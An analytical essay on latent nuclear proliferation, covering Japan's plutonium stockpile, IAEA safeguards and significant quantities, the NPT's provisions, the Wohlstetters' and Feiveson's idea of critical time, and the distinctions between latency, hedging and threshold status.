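# Latent proliferation: approaching a dangerous capability without a decision to acquire it

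## Civilian nuclear technology and the material for a bomb

Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a uranium enrichment plant and a large, nearly complete plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. At the end of 2024 it also had about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, most of it held abroad. All of this is lawful, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes for diversion to weapons, monitors the plants and the material in Japan. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) judge that Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months", but they find little public evidence that Tokyo has any active plan to do so. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* summarises a 2014 workshop at which one participant argued that Japan had never decided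 to develop the weapon and had pursued the technology for industrial reasons and for prestige.

Cases like this are called latent proliferation, in which a state comes close to a nuclear weapon through civilian work without anyone in its government having to decide to build one. The worry is nearly as old as the weapon, and the American Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered the misuse of civilian power programmes in 1946. It arises because the scarcest ingredient of a bomb is produced in the same kinds of plant that supply fuel to reactors.

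### Enrichment and reprocessing

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Weapons use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state has to produce them in specialised facilities. Levite and Dalton call this production the critical bottleneck on the way to a weapon, and the part that outsiders can most easily observe and count.

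One route to the material for a bomb is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise the share, today mostly by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes slightly. The same technology can also enrich uranium above 20 per cent, which the IAEA classes as highly enriched, and to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons programmes prefer. A state therefore needs much the same equipment to produce its own reactor fuel as it does to produce uranium for a bomb.

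The other route is plutonium, which a state can accumulate without seeking it. When uranium fuel burns in a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so ordinary power stations produce it as they run. While the plutonium stays in the spent fuel, it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste and cannot be used. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA estimates for planning purposes that it would take one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into finished metal components for a weapon, but one to three weeks if the plutonium were already separated into pure compounds. Both estimates assume that all the necessary facilities exist and that their operators have tested the processes.

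A country with no interest in weapons may still separate plutonium to reuse it as fuel. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (AP, 2026) describes Japan's reasons for doing so. Spent fuel can be disposed of as waste or recycled to extract uranium and plutonium for reuse. Japan insists on recycling, arguing that it stretches the energy supply of a resource-poor country and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. Japan also has no permanent disposal site, and the cooling pools at 17 of its nuclear power plants are nearly 80 per cent full. But a reactor designed to reuse plutonium, a key part of the plan, failed, and the plutonium accumulated.

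The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025), in *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024*, puts about 8.6 tonnes of Japan's plutonium in the country and about 35.8 tonnes abroad. According to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, British and French plants recovered no more plutonium from Japanese fuel in 2025, and no Japanese power station loaded new plutonium fuel. Four reactors that can use such fuel are due to operate in fiscal 2026. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) also expects construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant to finish that year, though the plant will not yet run or recover any plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (2026), in its *Announcement of Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan*, forecast that it would hold about 3.6 tonnes of the stock for research, which it plans to use in the experimental reactor Joyo.

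Each step in this energy policy has a civilian reason that makes sense by itself, but together the steps have left several tonnes of weapon-usable material on Japanese soil. One can still think the policy is a poor one, and some experts quoted in the Japanese debate want the government to consider direct disposal instead.

### The significant quantity

Analysts usually estimate how many bombs a stockpile could yield by using a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment. The plutonium figure applies to nearly every isotopic mixture, including the plutonium that ordinary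 power reactors produce.

By this measure, the 8.6 tonnes in Japan is about 1,075 significant quantities and the whole 44.4 tonnes is about 5,550, consistent with AP's remark that the stockpile could arm thousands of bombs. Even one delivery of ordinary reactor fuel can contain many significant quantities. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* records that 32 fuel assemblies containing 1,283 kg of plutonium, or about 160 significant quantities, arrived from France in 2025 for the Takahama power station.

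The unit has its critics, and people often misread it as the least material a bomb could need. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is a planning figure that includes an allowance for processing losses. Its main use is to set how often inspectors must visit a plant so that nobody can remove one bomb's worth of material between visits. The US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower figure. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as a political question. The choice between the two figures hardly matters for a stock the size of Japan's, but it matters a good deal in judging whether a small programme has enough for its first weapon.

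### Work without an ordinary civilian use

To build a weapon, a state that has the material still needs capabilities that nuclear power stations do not require. It must turn the material into a working explosive device, a step called weaponisation. Levite and Dalton stress that this takes dedicated know-how, people and facilities. If the state wants a weapon it can use in war, it also needs missiles or aircraft to carry the device, and armed forces trained to look after it and fire it.

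Levite and Dalton say that enriching uranium beyond 20 per cent, converting uranium or plutonium into metal, and casting that metal have few legitimate peaceful uses in present-day nuclear energy. A government can still usually cite a research purpose for these steps. No treaty outlaws them as such, and Levite and Dalton see no international consensus for a ban. There is therefore no clear line where civilian work ends. The civilian explanation becomes harder to believe as a programme moves from making fuel towards making a device, and observers have to judge how plausible it remains.

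### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and permits

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and four articles matter most for what such a state may do.

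Article II contains the central promise, "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The state also undertakes not to receive such devices from anyone else, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the agency's system of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting it. They apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, and their stated purpose is to prevent diversion to nuclear explosives. Exporters may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes only if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. The article also requires inspections to avoid hampering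 a country's economic or technological development.

Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, as long as this conforms with Articles I and II. (Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from handing over weapons or helping others make them.) No article mentions enrichment or reprocessing by name. Governments that run enrichment or reprocessing plants interpret this omission, together with Article IV, as permission.

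Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council, but it alone makes that judgement, and the article does not require it to give up material or plants it acquired while it was a member.

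Together, these articles forbid the weapon but protect most of the industry that could supply its core. The treaty does not define "manufacture", so it is unclear how far a state may go before it breaks Article II. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood this. On their account, many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to reverse course in an emergency, so the grey area was needed to get them to sign. One participant at the 2014 workshop made a similar argument, that allowing such capabilities was essential to the treaty's entry into force and wide acceptance.

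### What the IAEA inspects

Most non-nuclear-weapon states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under it, the agency looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared plants, and material or activities that the state has hidden altogether. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, check seals, review surveillance recordings and take samples. An additional protocol, which states adopt separately, gives the agency more information and access to more places, and the agency relies heavily on it to search for hidden activity.

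In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had additional protocols. For 75 states, the agency reached its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could reach that conclusion only for the material they had declared. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, as the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the agency's board in June. Japan also operates a laboratory at Rokkasho jointly with the agency.

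Safeguards coverage is incomplete. Nuclear Engineering International notes in its account of the 2024 results that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states only at selected facilities. A state with a comprehensive agreement may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. The standard example is submarine reactors. Inspection also depends on access. Without it, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities, according to a statement to the agency's board by EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

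A more basic limit is that the inspectors look for nuclear material. Levite and Dalton point out that the IAEA has no routine mandate to investigate weaponisation, delivery vehicles or military preparations unless the Security Council grants one in a specific case. When the agency plans its inspections, its analysts map the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire one significant quantity of material. According to the glossary, they do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them. A clean report on Japan therefore means that the inspectors found no sign of diverted or hidden material. It does not show how quickly Japan could make a bomb, or whether anyone in Tokyo wants one.

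### How many states have explored the bomb

Levite and Dalton count nine states with nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially declared its arsenal. Another four gave up their weapons. South Africa had built its own, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned Soviet weapons to Russia. A further 21 states, including Iraq, Iran, Libya, Sweden, Switzerland, Norway and Australia, explored nuclear weapons but do not have them.

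Excluding the three that inherited Soviet weapons, 31 states built the bomb or explored doing so, and ten of them built it. That ratio should be read with caution because "explored" covers very different degrees of effort, and the table gives neither dates nor any measure of how close each state came. Japan is among the 21 states that explored the option but did not build a bomb. This is consistent with the workshop participant's view that Japan never decided to develop a weapon only if a state can explore the option without deciding to pursue it.

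## The claim that a state can approach a bomb without deciding to build one

The term "latent proliferation" comes from Feiveson's Princeton doctoral thesis, *Latent Proliferation* (1972). He credits the idea to two colleagues at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where all three had spoken of "incipient proliferation" in the mid-1960s. He argued that by 1972 the technology and trained people needed to make warheads had spread widely, and that most states that wanted warheads could find a missile or aircraft to carry them. The main remaining obstacle was fissile material, which civilian power programmes were about to produce in bulk. He estimated that one bomb needed 10 kg of plutonium and expected the world's power reactors to discharge over 30,000 kg a year by 1980. Twenty to twenty-five countries outside the five nuclear-weapon states would each be producing at least 100 kg a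 year.

Feiveson measured a state's latent capacity by its "potential scope", the size of the weapons programme it could mount, and its "intensity", how quickly it could mount one. A tenth power reactor adds to the scope because it produces more plutonium, but it hardly adds to the intensity if the state already has enough plutonium for its first bombs. Intensity rises when a state directs research towards weapons, acquires missiles or aircraft that could carry them, gains independent control of nuclear material, or tests a device. Feiveson called these steps "decision-points", so the thesis that gave latent proliferation its name described a process that involves decisions.

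Feiveson argued that the decision to build a bomb depends on what a country already has. A government has little reason to start an expensive and uncertain weapons programme that will produce results only after it has left office. If the material is at hand and its predecessors have already spent much of the money, officials who want a bomb can prevail more easily. A state with a lot of unsafeguarded plutonium, he wrote, is therefore more likely to "stumble onto" a decision to build weapons. He gave France as an example of a country that had drifted to the bomb, but conceded in a footnote that the French programme might be better described as a persistent effort to keep military options open.

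### The Wohlstetters and critical time

The American strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter developed the argument later in the 1970s, and *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints the main texts. In "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (1976), Albert Wohlstetter argued that the civilian programmes then under way would carry many countries a long way towards a weapon under the existing rules. The remaining distance would be shorter and easier, so a smaller impulse would be enough to make them cover it. He wrote of a "Damoclean overhang" of countries near the edge of making bombs.

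He was not predicting a rush to build the bomb. Scientists and officials had forecast one several times, and a well-known study of the late 1950s suggested that without international control there might be ten new nuclear powers within five years. No such rush happened. In his view, the forecasters had assumed that countries would build the bomb once they could, whereas "political will is the key".

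Roberta Wohlstetter stated the claim most clearly in 1978, when she summarised *The Buddha Smiles*, her study of how Canadian and American civilian aid contributed to the device that India exploded in 1974. She wrote that a government can run a series of programmes that progressively reduce the time it would need to make a nuclear explosive. It can do so without announcing that it will make bombs, and even while saying, and possibly meaning, that it will not. It can also do so "consciously or unconsciously", whether it already intends to explode a device or leaves that decision until later.

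She called this shrinking period critical time, meaning the time a state would need to make a nuclear explosive once it decided to. Before he died in early 1966, the head of India's atomic energy commission said that India could make a bomb in eighteen months, and by that spring some Indians were claiming six. These were estimates of critical time, though they were political claims as well as technical ones. Because the decision is hypothetical, one can estimate critical time even for a state that will never decide to build a bomb. Critical time ends with a working explosive, so a state that has only the material for one still has some left.

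Feiveson used the same phrase differently, to mean how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing. He gave 20 days for a reprocessing plant and 120 days for a reactor or cooling pond. These figures depended partly on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

### Why "preserving the option" misleads

Roberta Wohlstetter thought it misleading to say, as commentators often do, that a government like India's is preserving the option of becoming a nuclear power. A sovereign state cannot give up that option for good, whatever it signs, because it can always change its mind and proceed from where it stands. Since every state therefore has the option, the phrase does not distinguish a country with one research reactor from a country with tonnes of plutonium. The word "preserving" also suggests that the state's position is not changing. If its critical time falls from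 six years to one, its position has changed a great deal, even if its official policy has not changed by a word.

Her objection to "preserving" is sound, but one could keep the word "option" and say that a civilian programme makes the option easier to use. However, "option" also implies that someone in the government means to keep the choice open. Her own wording describes how a state's position changes and is compatible with almost any account of what its leaders wanted.

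### The argument step by step

Neither Feiveson nor the Wohlstetters set the argument out as a list, but their texts together supply every part of it:

1. Civilian and military nuclear programmes share most of the steps towards a weapon.
2. Each shared step shortens critical time.
3. A government can justify each step without reference to weapons.
4. Critical time can therefore become very short although nobody has decided to acquire a weapon.
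5. A minor event can then tip the choice.

### How much the two routes share

Most of the knowledge and much of the equipment needed to build a bomb are part of ordinary civilian work, according to the 1980 *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*.

Plutonium from power stations can be used in a bomb, although scientists hoped in 1945 that it would not work as an explosive. Plutonium that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up the isotope plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early. In *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons*, the former weapon designer Theodore Taylor explains that even in a bomb of the 1945 type, such plutonium would not have lowered the likely yield below about 1 kiloton, compared with 20 kilotons for the original. American designers have known since the early 1950s how to avoid most of that loss.

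A better objection is that weapons programmes have usually been separate projects, which would suggest that power stations have little to do with them. Feiveson himself accepted that the American, Soviet and probably the Chinese decisions to build the bomb came before any civilian capability. *Nuclear Power and the Bomb* replies that opportunity matters more than history, and points out that a 2006 agreement with the United States allows India to run several of its power plants as part of its weapons complex. This reply is enough to defend the claim that the routes overlap, since that claim is about what the plants can do, but it provides no evidence that states tend to take the civilian route.

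In the 1970s, opponents of export limits argued that any country determined to have a bomb could build a simple plutonium-producing reactor by itself in perhaps four or five years, so civilian technology made little difference. Roberta Wohlstetter answered that very few governments were so determined. Many more had not made up their minds, had never seriously considered a weapon, or had considered one and sincerely rejected it. Such a government would never pay for a secret reactor, but it might adopt a civilian programme that eventually placed it within days of having the material for a bomb.

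### Which steps shorten critical time

The claim that each shared step shortens critical time is too strong, because the steps are very unequal. Albert Wohlstetter compared the facilities needed to extract plutonium from different sources, in 1976 prices. A plant for spent fuel requires heavy shielding and remote handling, and might cost $75 million to $100 million. Fresh fuel containing recycled plutonium is far less radioactive, and a laboratory costing about $235,000 could extract its plutonium. Converting separated plutonium into metal would take no more than a week in a facility costing about $1.4 million.

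On these figures, reprocessing accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost. A country gets only slightly closer to a bomb by building more reactors if it leaves the plutonium in the spent fuel. It gets much closer at once if it builds a reprocessing plant or imports fresh plutonium fuel.

### Civilian reasons, good and bad

Governments can nearly always give a civilian reason for a fuel plant, though it may be a weak one. Roberta Wohlstetter found no persuasive economic case for India's early decision to separate plutonium, which officials tied to a type of reactor that was still far off twenty years later. She added that American and British planners of the 1940s and 1950s had held similarly vague hopes for plutonium. A weak economic case is therefore poor evidence that a government wants a bomb. Governments can also build for prestige. Her husband recalled that the United States had made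 research reactors a matter of international prestige, even for countries with no trained staff to use them.

Exporters had their own civilian reasons. Albert Wohlstetter recorded that between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States shipped 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany. These shipments, made openly to allies, amounted to about 13 and 44 significant quantities.

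Civilian reasons become scarce as a state gets closer to a bomb, but governments can offer one at every stage and have done so even for the explosive. The United States once promoted nuclear explosions for civil engineering under the name Plowshare, and India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful.

### Whether weaponisation still needs a decision

The most serious difficulty is that a state with a stock of plutonium still has to turn it into a working device. If it does most of this work while it is obtaining the material, its critical time is roughly

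T = max(M, W) + A

where M is the time needed to obtain the material in usable form, W is the time needed to design the device and prepare its other parts, and A is the time for final assembly. A civilian programme can bring M close to zero. It does much less to W, and T cannot fall below W however much plutonium the state has.

Feiveson estimated that an industrialised country that already had the material would need two to three years from when it directed its research towards weapons. The much shorter times quoted in this debate usually refer to M alone. Albert Wohlstetter's figure of a week is for converting plutonium into metal, and Roberta Wohlstetter's "within days" is for acquiring material for explosives. So civilian work alone might bring a state within days of having the material and still leave it months or years from a bomb.

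To get closer, someone has to authorise work on the device, and that seems to have happened in India, Roberta Wohlstetter's main example. She wrote that, on the public evidence, India's prime minister gave permission in late 1964 to reduce the critical time needed to make a bomb, and that this evidently led to design work and preparations to test the non-nuclear parts. India may have made some of its progress towards a bomb without deciding to, but its leaders chose to do the rest of the work.

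Her defenders have two replies. The first is that permission to do design work is not yet a decision to acquire the weapon. She says herself that the 1964 permission left open whether India would assemble or explode a device. The second is that W also shrinks as a country becomes more advanced. Feiveson thought that states doing research on fast plutonium reactors would inevitably gain part of the ability to do weapons research. Japan may be an example, since Levite and Dalton estimate that it is probably within months of a weapon.

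Both replies have some force, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one in the list. A technically advanced state may get within months or a few years of a bomb through work that nobody did in order to build a weapon. If it gets within weeks of one, someone has almost certainly authorised weapons research, which is a decision even if it is not the final one.

### What a minor event can tip

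The last step in the argument assumes that a government will build a bomb if the value it places on having one outweighs the remaining burden of getting it. In a 1979 essay with Gregory Jones, the Wohlstetters listed that burden as the time and money still needed and the political risk that others will find out and react. Civilian progress reduces the burden, so a government that was only slightly short of wanting the bomb may need only a small shock, such as a quarrel with an ally, to change its mind.

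But V may be negative if a government finds the bomb abhorrent or expects to lose an alliance by building it. In that case, neither a lower R nor a minor event will make a difference. Albert Wohlstetter's remark about political will can be read this way. In his account, American alliances and guarantees had kept V low in most of the countries that could have built a bomb.

Roberta Wohlstetter and Feiveson both thought that the capability could also change a state's motive, as its officials and scientists came to see a weapon as cheap and within reach. Their main examples were India and France. Both countries eventually tested a device, so these cases cannot show how often a state that can build a bomb does not build one.

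Her own statement about minor events was also narrower than the version in the list. She wrote that once critical time was short, a minor event, such as an American tilt towards Pakistan or the need for a distraction from a railway strike, could help determine the timing of a nuclear explosion. She added that the basic decision to come close to a bomb had to do with more fundamental, long-term interests.

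### Four meanings of "no decision point"

A decision point is an identifiable moment when someone with authority chooses to acquire the weapon. People who say that a state came close to the bomb without a decision point may be describing quite different histories.

The claim may mean that the government never made such a decision. Somebody approved each plant, but for electricity, industry or prestige, and the government never adopted a policy of building a weapon. The workshop participant who said that Japan had never decided to develop the bomb was describing a history of this kind. Such a history is hard to confirm, because a historian who finds no papers about weapons may be working from incomplete archives.

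People who make this claim may mean that many people each took a small part of the decision. Some officials want the weapon and obtain what they need piece by piece, through budgets and agreements between agencies. The cabinet never votes on the whole programme, so no one can point to the moment when the state as a whole decided. Feiveson relied on a history of French atomic policy that describes a small group guiding a military programme while governments wavered.

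Leaders may also have decided to build a bomb and hidden the decision from outsiders. Feiveson (2003), in *Nuclear Power, Nuclear Proliferation, and Global Warming*, warns that states that want weapons could use civilian plants and trained staff as cover or as a training ground. The Wohlstetters' 1979 essay describes the difficulty of detecting this as picking out military signals from civilian noise. Other governments can start to respond only once the military purpose is clear, and by then little of the critical time may be left.

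Finally, leaders may have discussed the weapon and chosen to put off the decision. Analysts usually call this hedging, which means deliberately building or keeping the means to make a weapon while holding back from making one. Taylor describes Sweden as a case of highly advanced latent proliferation. Sweden ran a secret programme to find out what it would have to do if it ever decided to build weapons. The programme included tests of implosion systems, which squeeze fissile material until it can sustain a chain reaction.

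Roberta Wohlstetter's phrase "consciously or unconsciously" covers all of these histories, which is fine for judging how close a state has come to a bomb. But people also cite the cases as proof that a state can get there with nobody intending it, and only a history in which nobody took the decision would prove that. India's prime minister gave his permission, a group of French officials wanted the bomb, and Sweden studied how to build one. Japan is a better candidate, but Levite and Dalton include it among the states that explored nuclear weapons.

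### Ministers who each approve one step

A thought experiment can at least show that a state could approach a bomb without deciding to build one. Imagine a country that would need eight years to build a bomb. Over three decades, seven energy ministers each approve one project, such as a research reactor, a training scheme or a fuel laboratory. Each project has a sound civilian reason and shortens this critical time by nine months. After the seventh, the country would need two years and nine months, though none of the approvals would have alarmed a reasonable colleague.

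This resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain from a heap still leaves a heap, so repeating the step often enough seems to imply that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if no nine-month period can take a country from being far from a bomb to being close to one, it seems that seven such periods together cannot either.

The only puzzle here is the word "close", which has no sharp boundary. Reductions in the critical time add up, so seven that are each harmless can be harmful together. The ministers' good faith is therefore no reason to deny that the country has moved a long way toward a bomb.

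Unlike with a heap of sand, someone in a real government can keep count. Suppose an official gives the fifth minister a note with the running total, and the minister reads it and approves the next project anyway. She has knowingly accepted a shorter critical time, so the word "unconsciously" no longer applies to her, though she still has not decided to acquire a bomb. If the cabinet then discusses the note and decides that the position is useful, the country is hedging. Its plants and critical time are the same as before, so a historian could learn of the change only from the note and the minutes of the meeting.

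### Two states with the same plants

Two states could have identical reactors, plutonium stocks and engineers, while one government abhors nuclear weapons and the other intends to build them as soon as its alliance breaks down. If neither has started to design a device, their critical times are equal, because critical time runs from a decision to build, even if that decision never comes. An inspector could not tell the two states apart by any measurement.

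A forecaster would still want to know each state's intentions. Roberta Wohlstetter accepted that intentions differ but argued that good ones offer no assurance, since a government with the purest motives may change its mind. Taylor adds that a different government may replace it. In 1978 Wohlstetter named Japan, Sweden and West Germany as countries whose intentions were exemplary on all the evidence, but whose programmes involved accumulating plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Almost fifty years later, none of them has built a bomb. This does not refute her, because she claimed only that their intentions could change, but it shows that a capable state can hold back for decades.

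Outsiders can also misjudge what a government intends. In 1973 Feiveson, who wrote the thesis on latent proliferation, reported a consensus among American experts that India would not explode a nuclear device, but India exploded one the following year.

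## Latency, hedging and threshold status

Analysts use the terms "latent", "hedging" and "threshold", often interchangeably, for a state that could build a bomb but has not built one. They disagree about whether each term implies that the state intends to have a weapons option. This matters for latent proliferation, which is supposed to bring a state close to a bomb without any such intention.

### A scale from latency to the bomb

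Levite and Dalton arrange latency, hedging and threshold status on a scale, with latency at the bottom. They define latency as the unintended accumulation of advanced nuclear capabilities, through peaceful or other military programmes, by a state that has no plan to create a weapons option. Most other writers use the word more broadly, for the ability to make a weapon whatever the holder intends. Hedging comes next, in which a state deliberately builds up the means to make a weapon but holds back for the time being. A threshold state has a critical time of about three to six months, which is how long it would take to build its first nuclear device after deciding to.

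| Stage | Rough time to a weapon | What the state has |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | More than two years | General technical capacity, with no weapons orientation |
| Hedging | More than six months | A deliberate option that it can reverse |
| Threshold | Three to six months | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponisation and possible means of delivery |
| Device nearly ready | Weeks | Separate components for a crude first weapon, and improvised delivery |
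| Weapons almost ready | Hours to days | Fissile cores and explosive packages, kept apart and not yet fitted to missiles or aircraft |
| Deliverable weapons | None | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft |

Latency and hedging differ in intention. Levite and Dalton compare a state to a mountaineer whose route begins as an easy uphill walk. On the lower slopes, an onlooker cannot tell from people's positions who is out for a walk and who is heading for the summit. Likewise, a country with a commercial power programme may look just like one using such a programme as cover.

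A hedging state reaches the threshold mainly by getting closer to a weapon, which takes progress on weaponisation, delivery and military preparation as well as fissile material. Levite and Dalton also include among the requirements a strategy for moving quickly to production and protecting the option in the meantime. A state may be further along in some of these areas than in others. For example, it may have nearly weapon-grade uranium but have done little work on a warhead.

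At the upper end, Levite and Dalton argue that a state has probably passed the threshold once it produces fissile cores and weapon components, even if it never assembles or tests them. People call this "a screwdriver's turn away" from a bomb. On the scale, the phrase means weeks away, but the essay also applies it to India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which could have assembled a device in hours or days.

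A nuclear test is a less reliable marker. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not begin producing a stockpile of weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa was preparing a test site in 1977 before it had produced any highly enriched uranium.

### Definitions with and without intention

Levite and Dalton first define a threshold state by the means it has, then list four features that every threshold state must have: an intention to reach the threshold, even if nobody has fully articulated it; a programme to acquire the capabilities; a plan to turn them quickly into weapons; and an idea of how to exploit the position politically. A state with the means but no such intention meets the first definition but not the second.

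The second definition also requires a threshold state to have intended to become one, which rules out reaching the threshold by accident. Whether any state has done so should depend on historical evidence rather than on the definition. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, writes in the foreword to the same essay that more countries are likely to head toward the threshold, "either intentionally or unintentionally". His concern is reasonable, but it makes sense only under the first definition.

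American officials have used the term "threshold state" without requiring intention. In August 2015 Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, applied it to Iran because the country had the capabilities and was very close to a weapon if it chose to build one. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio did so on the narrower ground that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Levite and Dalton, who quote both men, use a standard that Iran met a few years before mid-2025, years after Moniz had applied the label.

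Most definitions of latency also leave out intention. Pilat describes it as having many or all of the technologies, materials and skills needed to develop nuclear weapons, short of full operational weaponisation. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, treats latency as a spectrum. A country near the low end might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one near the high end might have large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles.

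*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) uses a simpler test, which counts a state as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. By this measure, 32 states have been latent at some time. The test makes latent states easy to count, but it leaves out weaponisation, which may account for most of the time a state still needs to build a weapon.

Hedging is the one term that always involves intention. Levite's *Never Say Never Again*, an article from the early 2000s, used it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had reversed their programmes, shown restraint or hedged. Levite placed hedging between pursuing a bomb and giving up the effort, and warned that some of these states might yet resume weapons development. Brewer adds that a state can hedge while moving away from a weapon, as Iran arguably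 did when it accepted limits under the 2015 nuclear deal but kept part of its programme.

Hedgers also differ in how far they go. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang (2022) distinguishes technical, insurance and hard hedging. Brewer explains that a hard hedger can produce weapon-grade material, has done theoretical work on weapons and worked on ways to deliver them, and has a mainstream domestic debate about whether to build the bomb.

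### Why a state might stop at the threshold

Levite and Dalton use past cases to identify seven possible reasons for seeking the threshold, and a government may have several at once. Being at the threshold gives leaders flexibility, because they can satisfy both supporters and opponents of the bomb while putting off the final choice. It offers some legitimacy, since no treaty bans a threshold capability as such. It can also reassure hawks that the option is still there, and doves and allies that the government has not taken it up.

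Levite and Dalton think leverage may matter most. A state can ask for benefits in return for going no further. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection.

The remaining reasons concern adversaries. Levite and Dalton use "dissuasion" for a state's threat to build a bomb if an opponent escalates a conflict or attacks its nuclear sites. They reserve "deterrence" for a threat to match an opponent's nuclear weapons, as Saudi leaders have said they would do if Iran acquired them. A state practices "offensive sanctuarization" when it subverts or attacks others at a low level of violence and relies on its ability to build a bomb to limit their reprisals.

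Despite these reasons for wanting threshold status, Levite and Dalton find that relatively few of the states that considered nuclear weapons chose to seek or keep it. Staying at the threshold costs money because plants and skills deteriorate, and other governments may wrongly conclude that the state is on its way to building a weapon. A government may also lose control of how close it gets if technical staff go further than officials have authorised or know about. A state could then begin by hedging deliberately and still make its last advances without a decision by its leaders.

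Leaders may also accept threshold status as a compromise when foreign pressure deters them from building the weapon they first wanted. Other governments may begin by seeking only a modest option and go further because their programmes succeed. Observers therefore cannot assume that a programme still serves its original purpose.

### Using the capability as a deterrent

In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) distinguishes three forms of what he calls latent nuclear deterrence, a strategy in which a state develops the technology for a bomb, stops short of building one, and uses its position to influence allies and adversaries.

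In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens only to acquire the weapon. In 1973, before it joined NATO, Spain showed US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study indicating that it could build one quickly, implying that the United States should do more to protect it. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build bombs after an invasion or other serious attack and then use them in retaliation. Deterrence by doubt works when others cannot be sure that the state still has no nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50 per cent chance that North Korea already had one or two, which may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994.

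Fuhrmann argues that such a strategy works best if the state has enrichment or reprocessing plants and a restrained programme. The plants make the threat credible because they shorten the time to a bomb. Restraint gives the target a reason to comply, which it would lack if it thought the state would build the bomb anyway. He classes a programme as unrestrained if the leadership has decided to develop the bomb, the work is a national priority with broad domestic support, and there is no intention to reverse course.

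His evidence comes from 20 case studies and from statistical models. States that combined these plants with restraint had fewer crises, and their adversaries were less likely to arm. American allies in this group also received more US troops. But states with restrained programmes may have seemed less threatening for other reasons too, so these comparisons alone do not show that latency produced the benefits.

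Tristan Volpe, whose work both Fuhrmann and Brewer discuss, thinks a state can be too close to a bomb. In his account, a state is best placed to extract concessions when it can produce fissile material but is not much further along. A state with less capability cannot make its threat believable, while one with more cannot convincingly promise to stop. Fuhrmann replies that being closer is better for deterrence, though he accepts that the state must still offer reassurance. Whitlark and Mehta say their own research suggests the deterrent benefits of latency may be overstated.

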